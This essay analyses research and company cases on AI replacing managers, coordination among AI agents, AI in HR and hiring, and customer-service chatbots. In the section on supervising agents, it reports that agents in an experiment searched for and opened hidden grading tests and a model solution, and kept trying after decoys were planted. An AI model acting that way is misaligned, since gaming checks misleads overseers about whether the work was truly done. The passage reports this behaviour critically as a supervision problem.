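Block is the closest thing to a trial of Dorsey and Botha's plan. In February 2026, it cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. In August, Dorsey said that AI was helping Block develop and ship products faster despite the cuts, and that other businesses could do the same. Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, reported these remarks alongside earnings that beat Wall Street's estimates.

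Those results make it unlikely that the cuts did Block serious harm in the first six months. They don't show that AI replaced its managers, because many of the people who left can't have been managers. Even if every manager had only four direct reports, Block would have had about 2,500 managers among its 10,000 employees, and it removed about 4,000 people. Block also has about 4,000 fewer people to coordinate, with or without AI. Dorsey has a strong interest in describing the reorganisation as a success, and he offered no comparison with a similar company that kept its managers.

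In November, the entertainment site Baller Alert reported further job cuts at Block (*Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*). The cuts could mean that the new system works so well that Block needs even fewer people, or equally that the company still had to reduce its costs.

Meta has gone further with spans of control, setting up an AI engineering team with up to 50 people per manager. A manager with 50 people has 48 minutes for each person in a 40-hour week. In the earlier example based on Farach's model, decisions that AI can't take over need two hours of the manager's time per person each week, which limits the span to 20. For a span of 50 to work, those decisions must take much less time, or people other than the manager must make them.

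Senior engineers may well do some of the management, since they can settle technical disputes, train newcomers and divide up the work without having anybody report to them. If ten of the 50 people under one manager at Meta each spent a day a week on this, they would do the work of two full-time managers, but the organisation chart would still show only one. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much time the team spends on management.

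### Measuring coordination after a cut

Profit can rise after a company removes managers even if its remaining staff find it harder to work together. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees running 200 projects, and each employee spends 10 hours a week on coordination. That is 500 hours a week per project. The company then cuts its staff to 6,000, who each spend 14 hours a week on coordination and can handle only 140 projects. Coordination now takes 600 hours a week per project, a fifth more. But if the average employee cost $150,000 a year, the company saves $600 million a year, and its profit may well go up.

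Products can also reach customers sooner while coordination gets slower. Suppose a new feature used to take ten weeks, six for coding and four for waiting on decisions and approvals. AI cuts the coding to two weeks, but the waiting grows to six weeks because there are fewer managers to ask. The feature now ships in eight weeks, so the chief executive can truthfully say the company has become faster, even though decisions and approvals take two weeks longer.

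Four other figures would give a better picture, especially together:

- **Decision time**, from when someone raises a question until people can act on the answer. A company can shorten it by consulting nobody, so it should also count how many decisions it later reverses.
- **Rework**, meaning the hours people spend redoing work because two teams built the same thing or their parts didn't fit together.
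- **Coordination hours per finished project**, including meetings, messages, reports and the time people spend checking AI summaries.
- **Turnover**, counting only people who chose to leave. After large job cuts, some leave because they fear the next round, so the best comparison is with departments that also lost staff but kept their managers.

A company that planned to remove a management layer everywhere could start with half of its departments, chosen at random, and compare these figures between the two halves. It would need to include the hours of senior executives and neighbouring departments, because otherwise a department whose staff took all their problems to the chief executive, as Google's engineers did, would appear to have saved time.

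## Do AI agents themselves need coordinating?

Work still needs coordinating when AI agents replace staff. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task with several steps. When several agents share a task, one of them or a person has to divide it, give each agent the information it needs and combine the results. In experiments, teams of agents did much better than single agents at financial analysis and much worse at planning where each step depends on the last. The messages that agents send each other cost little compared with wages. The time staff spend instructing agents and checking their work costs more, and researchers know less about it.

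### What a handover between agents costs

A single agent works from one running record of what it has read and done. If it hands part of the task to another agent, it usually passes on only a summary of that record. The second agent must read the summary and its own instructions before it starts. This reading and writing uses computation, which companies usually buy by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word.

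The summary can also leave out something important. Suppose one agent reports that a supplier charges $40 a unit but omits the additional $10 a unit for delivery. A second agent uses the $40 to budget for 1,000 units, so the budget is $10,000 too low. A third agent, which has never seen the price list, recommends the supplier because its total is the lowest. Another agent could catch the mistake by checking the figures against the original documents, but that takes more computation.

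### Where a team does better than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested single agents and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams the same tools and about the same total budget for reasoning. The teams differed in who could communicate with whom:

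- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, one agent, called the orchestrator, divides the task among the others and checks their work.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate the answer with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also exchange messages directly.

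The centralised team is the closest to a manager with staff. The table compares its success rate with that of a single agent.

| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 62% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% |
| Computer administration and similar technical jobs | 34% | 28% |
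| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. The Minecraft tasks were harder to divide, and all four kinds of team did worse at them than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

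Across all six sets, centralised teams succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time and single agents 46.6 per cent. But the teams averaged 27.7 turns (rounds of reasoning and response), compared with 7.2 for single agents. Hybrid teams took 44.3 turns and did slightly worse.

Kim and colleagues estimate that errors spread 17.2 times as much in independent teams as in a single agent's work, but only 4.4 times as much in centralised teams, where the orchestrator could catch mistakes before combining the answers. These estimates measure the extra work that errors caused, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 53 per cent for single agents. Centralised teams lost track of earlier information less often than single agents did, so dividing the work doesn't always lose context.

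Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend to help when a single agent succeeds at fewer than about 45 per cent of tasks, and tend to make results worse above that. When a single agent already does well, a team has little room to improve on it but still has to spend effort on coordination. The financial and Minecraft results fit the rule, but the technical jobs don't, because the centralised team did worse there even though single agents succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. If the rule holds, companies will have less reason to use teams of agents as models improve.

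### What later experiments found

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They compared single agents with teams of three in about 7,950 conversations, with another AI model playing the customer. In each team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent worked with the company's database and a third advised on its policies.

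The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. On average, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower. In two combinations, the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45 per cent, the range where the rule predicts that a team will help. The team did 13 points worse in one and 22 points worse in the other.

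Part of the reason is that the team was badly set up. The orchestrator couldn't see descriptions of the database tools, so it often asked for tools that didn't exist or gave the wrong details. When ordered to change data, the database agent did exactly as told only a quarter of the time. This rose to 13 out of 18 when Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the descriptions in a small trial, but they did not repeat the whole experiment. The teams also often ran out of their computing budget. Without a limit, the team matched a single agent in one of the two combinations below 45 per cent, but used 5.5 times as many tokens. It still did worse in the other.

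The experiment therefore shows how much a poor handover can hurt performance, but not how well a better-designed team of agents would do. Most of the models were also small and cheap. A company that wants to automate customer service with such models should probably start with a single agent and use a team only if it does better in tests.

Some of the advantage researchers have found for teams of AI agents comes from using more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies, several of which had compared a team with one attempt by a single agent. A team of five gets five attempts, so it is fairer to compare it with the most common answer from five attempts by one agent. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single attempt, the team showed no advantage over repeated attempts.

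In one of the nine studies, taking a vote on five agents' initial answers worked better than having the agents debate. The vote was right 74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent for debate and 67.0 per cent for single attempts.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) also found that single agents did at least as well as teams on questions that need several steps of reasoning, if both could do the same amount of thinking. They expect teams to become competitive when one agent can't make good use of all the information it is given. That could easily happen to an agent that has to read all of a large company's records, as in Dorsey and Botha's plan.

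### Copies that could not agree

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 attempts at programming tasks by groups of up to sixteen copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than Kim and colleagues had used. In one task, each agent knew only part of what the program had to do. Two agents exchanged about six messages, four exchanged 29 and eight exchanged 71. The number of messages grew faster than the team, as Brooks had warned, although each pair of agents exchanged fewer messages as the team got larger.

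The growth did not continue on a longer, sixteen-step task. Teams of eight and sixteen agents both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams mostly addressed everyone at once. This supports Klein and Wieczorek's view that coordination among agents doesn't have to grow with the number of pairs. But a job can still have too many agents. When eight agents shared a task with only four parts, the four without a part sent 62 per cent of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything.

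Other experiments also suggest a limit on useful team size. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as the number of agents grew. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members.

The worst failure that Destefanis and Aste found happened at a handover. Teams of two and four agents each completed an eight-step invoice calculation in nine out of ten attempts. With eight agents, one for each step, all ten attempts failed because the agents never agreed on whether to round the figures at each step or only at the end. They discussed rounding every time, but the question fell between two agents' steps and neither was responsible for it.

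Naming one agent as coordinator did not reliably help. The other agents didn't send it more of their messages, and teams with a coordinator were no more successful overall. These coordinators had little role beyond the title, whereas the other agents' work had to pass through Kim and colleagues' orchestrators.

These results are some evidence against Patel's idea of a firm staffed by copies of one AI. The agents were identical copies, yet they couldn't agree on rounding. But they had to communicate through messages and files, which Patel's copies would not need, so his prediction could still come true.

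For now, a company may not mind if its agents communicate more than necessary, because an employee's time can cost much more than the text. In the task where each agent knew only part of the program, the text that eight agents wrote in one attempt cost about $4.30, or $2.50 if they had to coordinate through shared files, not counting the cost of rereading earlier text. An employee who costs $50 an hour and spends half an hour finding a rounding error adds $25.

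### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic has put one agent in charge of another in a real but very small business. In *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its model Claude, called Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply.

For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to set goals and approve strategies, as The Decoder describes. The business opened in New York and London and became profitable. CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two* repeats Anthropic's figure that Claudius gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts after Anthropic added Seymour Cash.

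The manager may account for little of the improvement. Anthropic had also switched to stronger models and given Claudius better tools for research, customer records and stock control. According to newsmode's *Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's account, procedures and price checks helped more than pressure did. A shop doesn't need a manager to stop an agent from selling below cost, because it can set a fixed minimum price.

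### What happens when a person works with an agent

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied how people coordinate with agents in an experiment with 2,234 participants. They randomly paired each participant with either another person or an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and didn't reveal which until afterwards. The pairs had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could send messages, write text and choose or generate images, but only people could submit the finished advertisements.

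People working with an AI agent sent 56 per cent more messages than people working with another person, and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. More of their messages were about the task, such as instructions and plans, and fewer were social or emotional.

People working with an agent also submitted 50 per cent more advertisements each than people in human pairs, so they wrote about as many messages per advertisement. They saved work by doing less editing themselves. Human pairs still produced more in total because they had two workers, submitting about eight advertisements compared with about six from a person and an agent.

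Independent raters gave advertisements made with agents higher marks for text but lower marks for images. These advertisements were also more similar to one another. When Ju and Aral ran nearly 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, the two groups' advertisements performed about equally well.

An employer willing to accept somewhat less output for half the wages might conclude that an agent can replace one of two colleagues. But everyone in the experiment worked with either an agent or a colleague, so part of the gain per person may have come from not having to coordinate with a colleague. The agent was also a 2024 model, and newer ones may need fewer instructions.

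### Agents on the organisation chart

In July 2026, Block released Buzz, a workspace that combines team chat with code storage and automated workflows. Each agent in Buzz has its own account, cryptographic keys and permissions, whereas most chat programs let an AI assistant use a person's account, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). Agents can post messages, review code and start routine tasks. Buzz records each action under the agent's own identity, so staff can trace a mistake to the agent that made it, but a person still has to decide what each agent may do.

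Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer and chief operating officer, expects more companies to include agents in their organisation charts. She said that agents, much like people, "need to be developed over time" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). They need context and information, and must understand goals that may change. She expects employees to be responsible for training and deploying them.

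Managers do much the same for new staff. If Ahuja is right, removing middle managers at Block won't remove all of their work, because the remaining employees will have to do some of it for agents.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers have not yet established how many agents one person can supervise. Ju and Aral gave each person only one agent. Some employees in the Berkeley study ran several at once, but the researchers didn't measure how the number of agents affected the work. In Farach's model, decisions about pay and promotion help limit how many people a manager can supervise. Agents don't need those decisions, but someone has to check what they produce.

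The number of agents an employee can supervise depends on how many tasks each agent does and how much checking the work needs. Suppose an employee has 30 hours a week for supervision and each agent finishes 100 tasks a week. If the employee spends three minutes instructing the agent for each task and six minutes checking the result, each agent takes up 15 hours, so the employee can supervise two. If the agents become twice as fast, the employee can supervise only one. If they instead become reliable enough for the employee to check only one task in ten, each agent takes up six hours and the employee can supervise five. A company comparing teams should therefore count correct tasks per hour of supervision, because the number of agents is a poor measure of how much work a person can oversee.

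An orchestrator could reduce the work by giving the employee a single agent to deal with. But the employee would then depend on the orchestrator's report of what the other agents had done, and in Yang and Shi's experiment the agent below the orchestrator often did not carry out the orchestrator's instructions as written.

Checking only the final result can also miss how agents produced it. Destefanis and Aste graded the programs with hidden tests, and found that agents had opened the tests and a model solution without being told to look for them. They then replaced these files with decoys and ran 244 more attempts. The agents still tried to reach the hidden material in four-fifths of them. A supervisor who saw only that a program had passed its tests would not have known whether the agents had solved the problem or copied the answer.

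An employer could find out how many agents its staff can handle by randomly assigning employees one, three or ten agents to do the same kind of work. Someone else would need to recheck a sample of the finished tasks, because an overloaded employee may approve more work by missing more mistakes.

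## What happens when AI does human-resources work?

Human-resources (HR) departments answer employees' questions, process transactions such as transfers and leave, hire people, and handle disputes and other sensitive cases. At IBM, AI now answers most questions and carries out many transactions, while people still handle the difficult cases. In hiring, AI sorts applications and has begun to interview applicants. A large experiment found that applicants interviewed by AI were more likely to get a job and still be in it a month later, but recruiters made every hiring decision. IBM's figures show that its HR department costs less to run, but it is harder to tell how much effort the company's employees have saved.

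### How IBM moved its employees to a chatbot

IBM introduced its HR chatbot, AskHR, in 2017, and almost nobody used it. Employees could still phone HR, send an email or ask someone in person. In IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise*, HR chief Nickle LaMoreaux says that in 2018 the company closed the HR phone line and email address and withdrew the HR advisers who had supported 21,000 first-line managers, so everyone had to start with AskHR.

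Employees disliked the change at first. IBM's Net Promoter Score, the percentage of people who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who are unhappy with it, fell from +19 to −35, according to HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO*. It later rose to +74, as IBM improved the chatbot and let it carry out transactions as well as answer questions.

IBM employees can use AskHR to ask about a payslip or the sickness policy, book a holiday or request a letter confirming employment. Managers can use it to transfer staff or change their pay. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* explains that a language model works out which part of HR a request belongs to, and the system then answers it or starts the transaction. AskHR handled more than 11.5 million interactions in 2024. That has since grown to about 16 million a year, including 1.1 million automated transactions, according to Futurum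 Research's *IBM as Client Zero* (2026), a study IBM commissioned.

IBM says 94 per cent of interactions stay within AskHR and the other 6 per cent go to an HR specialist. In an example from LaMoreaux, a manager asks about an employee who is performing badly, and AskHR may refer the manager to someone skilled in creating learning plans. AskHR also processes the paperwork when somebody leaves, which is much easier to automate than deciding whom to dismiss or hearing that person's objections.

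### A cheaper HR department or less work for employees?

The 94 per cent is a containment rate, so it includes employees who gave up or acted on a wrong answer. IBM also describes the figure inconsistently. LaMoreaux applies it to all interactions, while the case study applies it only to "common questions". IBM's *watsonx Orchestrate handles 94% of our common HR tasks* claims that AI cut HR workloads by 94 per cent.

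The workload claim doesn't follow from the containment rate, because the questions that still reach a person are probably the hardest. Suppose HR staff used to answer 1,000 questions, of which 940 took three minutes each and 60 took an hour each. They spent 47 hours on the easy questions and 60 on the hard ones. If AI takes over all the easy ones, it handles 94 per cent of the questions but reduces HR's work by only 44 per cent.

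The share of conversations that involve a person may also be higher than 6 per cent. IBM's case study reports 2.1 million conversations a year as well as the 11.5 million interactions, so a conversation seems to contain five or six interactions. Six per cent of the interactions is 690,000. If each came from a different conversation, about a third of all conversations would have ended with a person.

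| IBM's figure | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| Employment letters take 30 seconds instead of up to two days | Employees, who wait less |
| Managers complete HR transactions 75 per cent faster | Managers, unless HR staff used to do the work for them |
| Satisfaction went from +19 to −35 and then +74 | Employees, after a period of worse service |
| 99 per cent of managers use AskHR | Unclear, because IBM closed the alternatives |
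| 94 per cent of interactions stay within AskHR | HR staff, and employees if the answers were right |
| Support tickets fell by 75 per cent from 2016 | HR staff, and employees if their problems were solved |
| HR operating costs fell by 40 per cent in four years | IBM |

The satisfaction score is the best sign that employees eventually gained, but it doesn't measure their time, and small changes in that time add up. If each of the 21,000 managers spent an extra half-hour a week on HR matters after losing an HR adviser, the extra time would equal the working hours of about 260 full-time staff. If AskHR now saves each of them half an hour a week, the gain is just as large.

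Some of the improvement came from simpler rules. LaMoreaux's team had to justify and simplify each process before automating it, and IBM merged more than 25 types of leave into one. That change saves employees time even without a chatbot, because they no longer have to work out which type applies.

All of these figures come from IBM, which sells the software behind AskHR, or from research it paid for. An independent test would follow a sample of questions until employees had a correct answer, and record how much time employees and HR staff spent on each one.

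### The jobs IBM cut and the jobs it added

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in May 2025 that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred HR employees, according to Slashdot's *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers*. IBM then hired more programmers and salespeople. "Our total employment has actually gone up," Krishna said in an interview quoted in SHRM's *IBM Embraces AI, Reduces HR Roles*.

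IBM's published headcount fell from 282,200 in 2023 to 270,300 in 2024 and 264,300 in 2025, according to its *Data and Policies*. These figures exclude subsidiaries that IBM only partly owns. Krishna may have been thinking of a different period. A couple of hundred HR jobs can explain very little of the 17,900 drop. They are also far fewer than the roughly 7,800 back-office jobs that, in 2023, Krishna said AI could replace within five years, as reported by Ford (2023) in *IBM’s CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*.

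LaMoreaux says she needs more entry-level HR staff than she did before AskHR. They learn to answer complex questions and contact employees who report a bad experience with the chatbot. PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles* reports that they also correct the chatbot's output. This validation work makes the number of HR jobs a poor measure of how much work AI has removed. IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. LaMoreaux warns that cutting junior jobs could lead to a shortage of mid-level managers later (Fore, 2026, *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs*).

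### An experiment with AI interviewers

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested whether AI could replace recruiters in job interviews. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose between the two.

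The AI interviewer spoke to applicants by phone and told them at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to offer a job.

| Share of all applicants who | Interviewed by a recruiter | Interviewed by AI |
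|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews therefore led to about ten more offers and eight more employees who stayed at least a month. In relative terms, offers rose by 12 per cent, job starts by 18 per cent and one-month retention by 17 per cent. Only 15 per cent of the PSG recruiters surveyed had predicted more offers after AI interviews, and 61 per cent had expected the interviews to be worse.

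Jabarian and Henkel think recruiters made more offers after AI interviews because the AI collected more useful information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for recruiters, who more often ended an interview early because an applicant didn't meet a requirement. Another possible explanation is that recruiters judged the AI's interviews from recordings, and people may judge an applicant differently when they haven't conducted the interview themselves. But the applicants who accepted offers after an AI interview were also more likely to start work and stay, so recruiters don't seem to have become careless. In an updated version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

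Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI, probably in part because they could have the interview immediately. Those who chose a recruiter did slightly better on the tests, so an employer could treat the choice as information about an applicant. A follow-up described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* concludes that weaker applicants would lose out if employers did so.

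Applicants assigned to the AI were about as satisfied as the others, though they found the conversation less natural. Fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent), but only 14 per cent of those invited to the survey completed it. About 5 per cent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and 7 per cent because the system failed.

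### Only the interview was automated

PSG's hiring process has eight steps, from creating an applicant's profile to training the new employee. The experiment changed who did only one of them, so it doesn't show that AI could choose whom to hire.

Automation also made interviews happen sooner but delayed offers. Among people who applied online and later started a job, the median wait for an interview fell from about twelve hours to eight. But the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted. Overall, hiring took a median of 22 days with AI and 19 without, although chance could explain that difference.

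These figures measure days in a queue, so they don't show how many minutes recruiters spent on each review, which determines whether the company saves labour. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview costs $2.48 when conducted by a recruiter in a low-wage country and between $1.30 and $3.03 when conducted by AI. At the lowest AI cost, the company saves $1.18, a little under half the cost of the recruiter's interview. That saving would disappear if each review took a recruiter extra time equal to half an interview. AI is more likely to save money where wages are higher.

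Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that AI interviewers currently suit jobs with many applicants and structured interviews. Speaking well also matters in customer service. For other jobs, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruiting, warns that an AI interview can run smoothly and still reward a way of talking that is unrelated to the work. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study ended.

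### More applications and more screening

Applicants can also use AI chatbots to tailor a CV and covering letter to a job in minutes, which makes it easy to apply for many more jobs. The problem of too many applications is older than chatbots. *Better Together* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted recruitment, cites experimental evidence of it from 2021.

Suppose a person used to send ten job applications a week, spending half an hour on each, and now sends thirty, spending ten minutes on each. The person still spends five hours a week applying. If everyone does the same, employers receive three times as many applications for the same number of jobs. A recruiter who needed ten hours to read 200 applications for a post now needs thirty hours to read 600.

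Recruiters may also learn less from the applications. PSG, for example, scores online applicants by how much detail they provide and turns away those with low scores. That works as long as writing more takes effort, because people who are keen on the job will write more. A chatbot can add detail for someone who is barely interested, or invent experience that a recruiter then has to check.

Employers can respond by having AI reject most applications before anyone reads them, or by having it interview everybody. Interviewing gives applicants more of a chance, but at PSG a recruiter still had to review the results, so three times as many applicants would mean a longer queue. Some employers also automate part of that review. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies now widely use AI to assess recorded answers to interview questions.

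Many applicants believe AI has already evaluated them. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment with about 1,900 people, 75 per cent said AI had evaluated them before and 13 per cent weren't sure. The participants came from an online panel, so the share among all job-seekers may differ.

### Mobley v. Workday

Automated screening has also created legal work. Many employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued the company for discrimination, including age discrimination. He says its software screened him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

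In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at each employer, because some of the tools learn from that employer's own workforce. Lin decided that using one system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" was enough of a common policy at this stage, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday also denies that it rejects applicants. Lin answered that a low score might amount to a recommendation not to hire.

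A mistake in one shared system can spread widely, as with Dorsey and Botha's world model. If a hundred employers use the same scoring system, it may give an applicant a low score every time, whereas one of a hundred recruiters might have liked the CV. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that Lin accepted that the case could include hundreds of millions of people.

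The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that permission for others to join the case is easy to get at this stage, and that Workday can ask the judge to withdraw it once both sides have gathered evidence. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over practices that unintentionally harm older people, but the judge disagreed. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in June she also refused to dismiss claims under California law, and that by 6 July she had refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question.

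Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that use its software, but those employers may have to supply evidence. A court document of August 2025, published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse (2025), sets out a plan to obtain evidence from Workday's customers about how the software treated each person who joined the case. An employer that bought the software to avoid reading applications may have to search its records to find out what happened to them.

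## Do chatbots serve customers as well as human agents do?

Customers usually get through to a chatbot faster than to a human agent, but a chatbot has been less likely to solve their problem. In one survey, human agents resolved about twice the share of requests that chatbots did. The strongest experiment, at the Chinese shopping site Taobao, tested AI that employees supervised. Customers gave the AI lower ratings than they gave human agents, but were not significantly more likely to contact the company again about the same problem. But employees took over nearly two-thirds of the AI's chats, so the experiment doesn't show how the AI would have done without them.

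Researchers reach different conclusions about chatbots depending on whether they measure customers' preferences, satisfaction or solved problems, because these don't always match. A customer who prefers human agents and rates a chatbot poorly may still get a refund from it, while another may enjoy a friendly chat that doesn't solve their problem.

### What people think of chatbots and what they do

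Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 327 experiments that compared machines with human employees. Seventy-two tested chatbots, and the rest tested robots or algorithms. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to chatbots than to human agents (a correlation of −0.12). If one customer served by a chatbot and one served by a human were picked at random, the human agent's customer would respond more favourably about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

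The gap was larger when researchers asked about the chatbot itself (−0.24) than when they asked about the company using it (−0.06). Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but choose them and buy from them as readily as they do with people. For chatbots, however, only seven results cover buying and similar behaviour, and their combined margin of error is about 0.22 in either direction. Gelbrich and colleagues treat a disadvantage of up to 0.1 as no real difference, but the true disadvantage could be much larger than that.

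People responded better to chatbots than to human agents when the subject was embarrassing, presumably because a chatbot can't judge them. Chatbots did about as well as human agents at delivering bad news. Giving a chatbot a name helped, but making it look human did not.

More recent experiments found a smaller disadvantage, either because chatbots had improved or because customers had got used to them. But the experiments end in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 70 per cent of them, people responded to an imagined situation, so a chatbot's failure had no real consequences for them. Aalborg University quotes Roschk as recommending that companies use the technology to relieve employees of demanding tasks, and he does not see the results as a case for replacing staff.

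A newer meta-analysis also found that customers respond less favourably to AI on average. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 95 articles with 82,751 participants. It also covers recommendation algorithms and services that had no human employee before, so the average is weak evidence of the size of the gap between a chatbot and a human agent.

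### Simple requests and conversations that need warmth

Chatbots suit some requests much better than others, which an average can hide. Baghirov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots versus human agents in customer satisfaction*, analysed 887 chats at an investment firm and ran an experiment with 989 people. Chatbots did better in transactional exchanges, where customers mainly want competence. Human agents did better where the relationship mattered, because their warmth created trust, which made customers more satisfied and more likely to stay. For example, an investor may be happy to get a tax form from a chatbot but want to talk to a person after losing a third of their savings.

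The chats alone would be weak evidence, because customers may bring different problems to chatbots than to people. The experiment makes the pattern more believable.

Imitating a human agent's friendliness may make a chatbot less pleasant to deal with. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), 386 people read a dialogue with an AI in a commercial setting. Average satisfaction was 4.91 when the dialogue included friendly conversation that the task didn't require, and 5.79 without it. The participants only read a script and did not talk to the chatbot themselves.

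Astvansh's *The Limits of Chatbots in Customer Service Today* describes an analysis of more than half a million conversations at a large North American retailer. Most were about orders, coupons, products, shipping, accounts or payments. Customers rarely used chatbots for questions about shipping or payment, which often involve more detailed or sensitive information. Human agents also matched customers' wording more closely than chatbots did, and customers replied sooner to human agents whose wording was closer to their own.

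Quick replies, which Astvansh treats as a sign of engagement, don't show that the customer got any help. An angry customer may also reply quickly, and one whose problem the chatbot solves in one message has no reason to reply at all. The figures on shipping and payment are more useful to a company, and they support Astvansh's recommendation that it find out why a customer is getting in touch before deciding who should answer.

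### Does it matter whether customers know it is a chatbot?

Telling customers they were talking to a machine used to greatly reduce sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, published in 2019, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable, although it was just as competent.

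Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2023 that people who thought they were dealing with a bot gave the service lower ratings, whether or not they were right, according to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers*. The main reason was that they thought companies automated for their own benefit. In one experiment, however, people rated a bot higher than a person when the bot answered every question and was much faster. So customers may forgive a company for automating if they benefit too.

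Later experiments suggest that the effect is now smaller, at least in some situations. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested a chatbot that phoned 11,000 Chinese truck drivers about freight. Identifying it as a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11 per cent. In Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, few applicants refused to talk to the AI interviewer, although it told them it was an AI. But truck drivers looking for loads and applicants looking for jobs have a reason to keep talking, unlike people who get an unexpected sales call, so these results may not mean that attitudes have changed.

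*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments on a large international shopping site in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3 per cent, according to Columbia Business School. The experiments compared it with the site's standard service rather than with human agents, so the result doesn't show that a person would have sold less. One of the researchers worked for the site and two others were its consultants.

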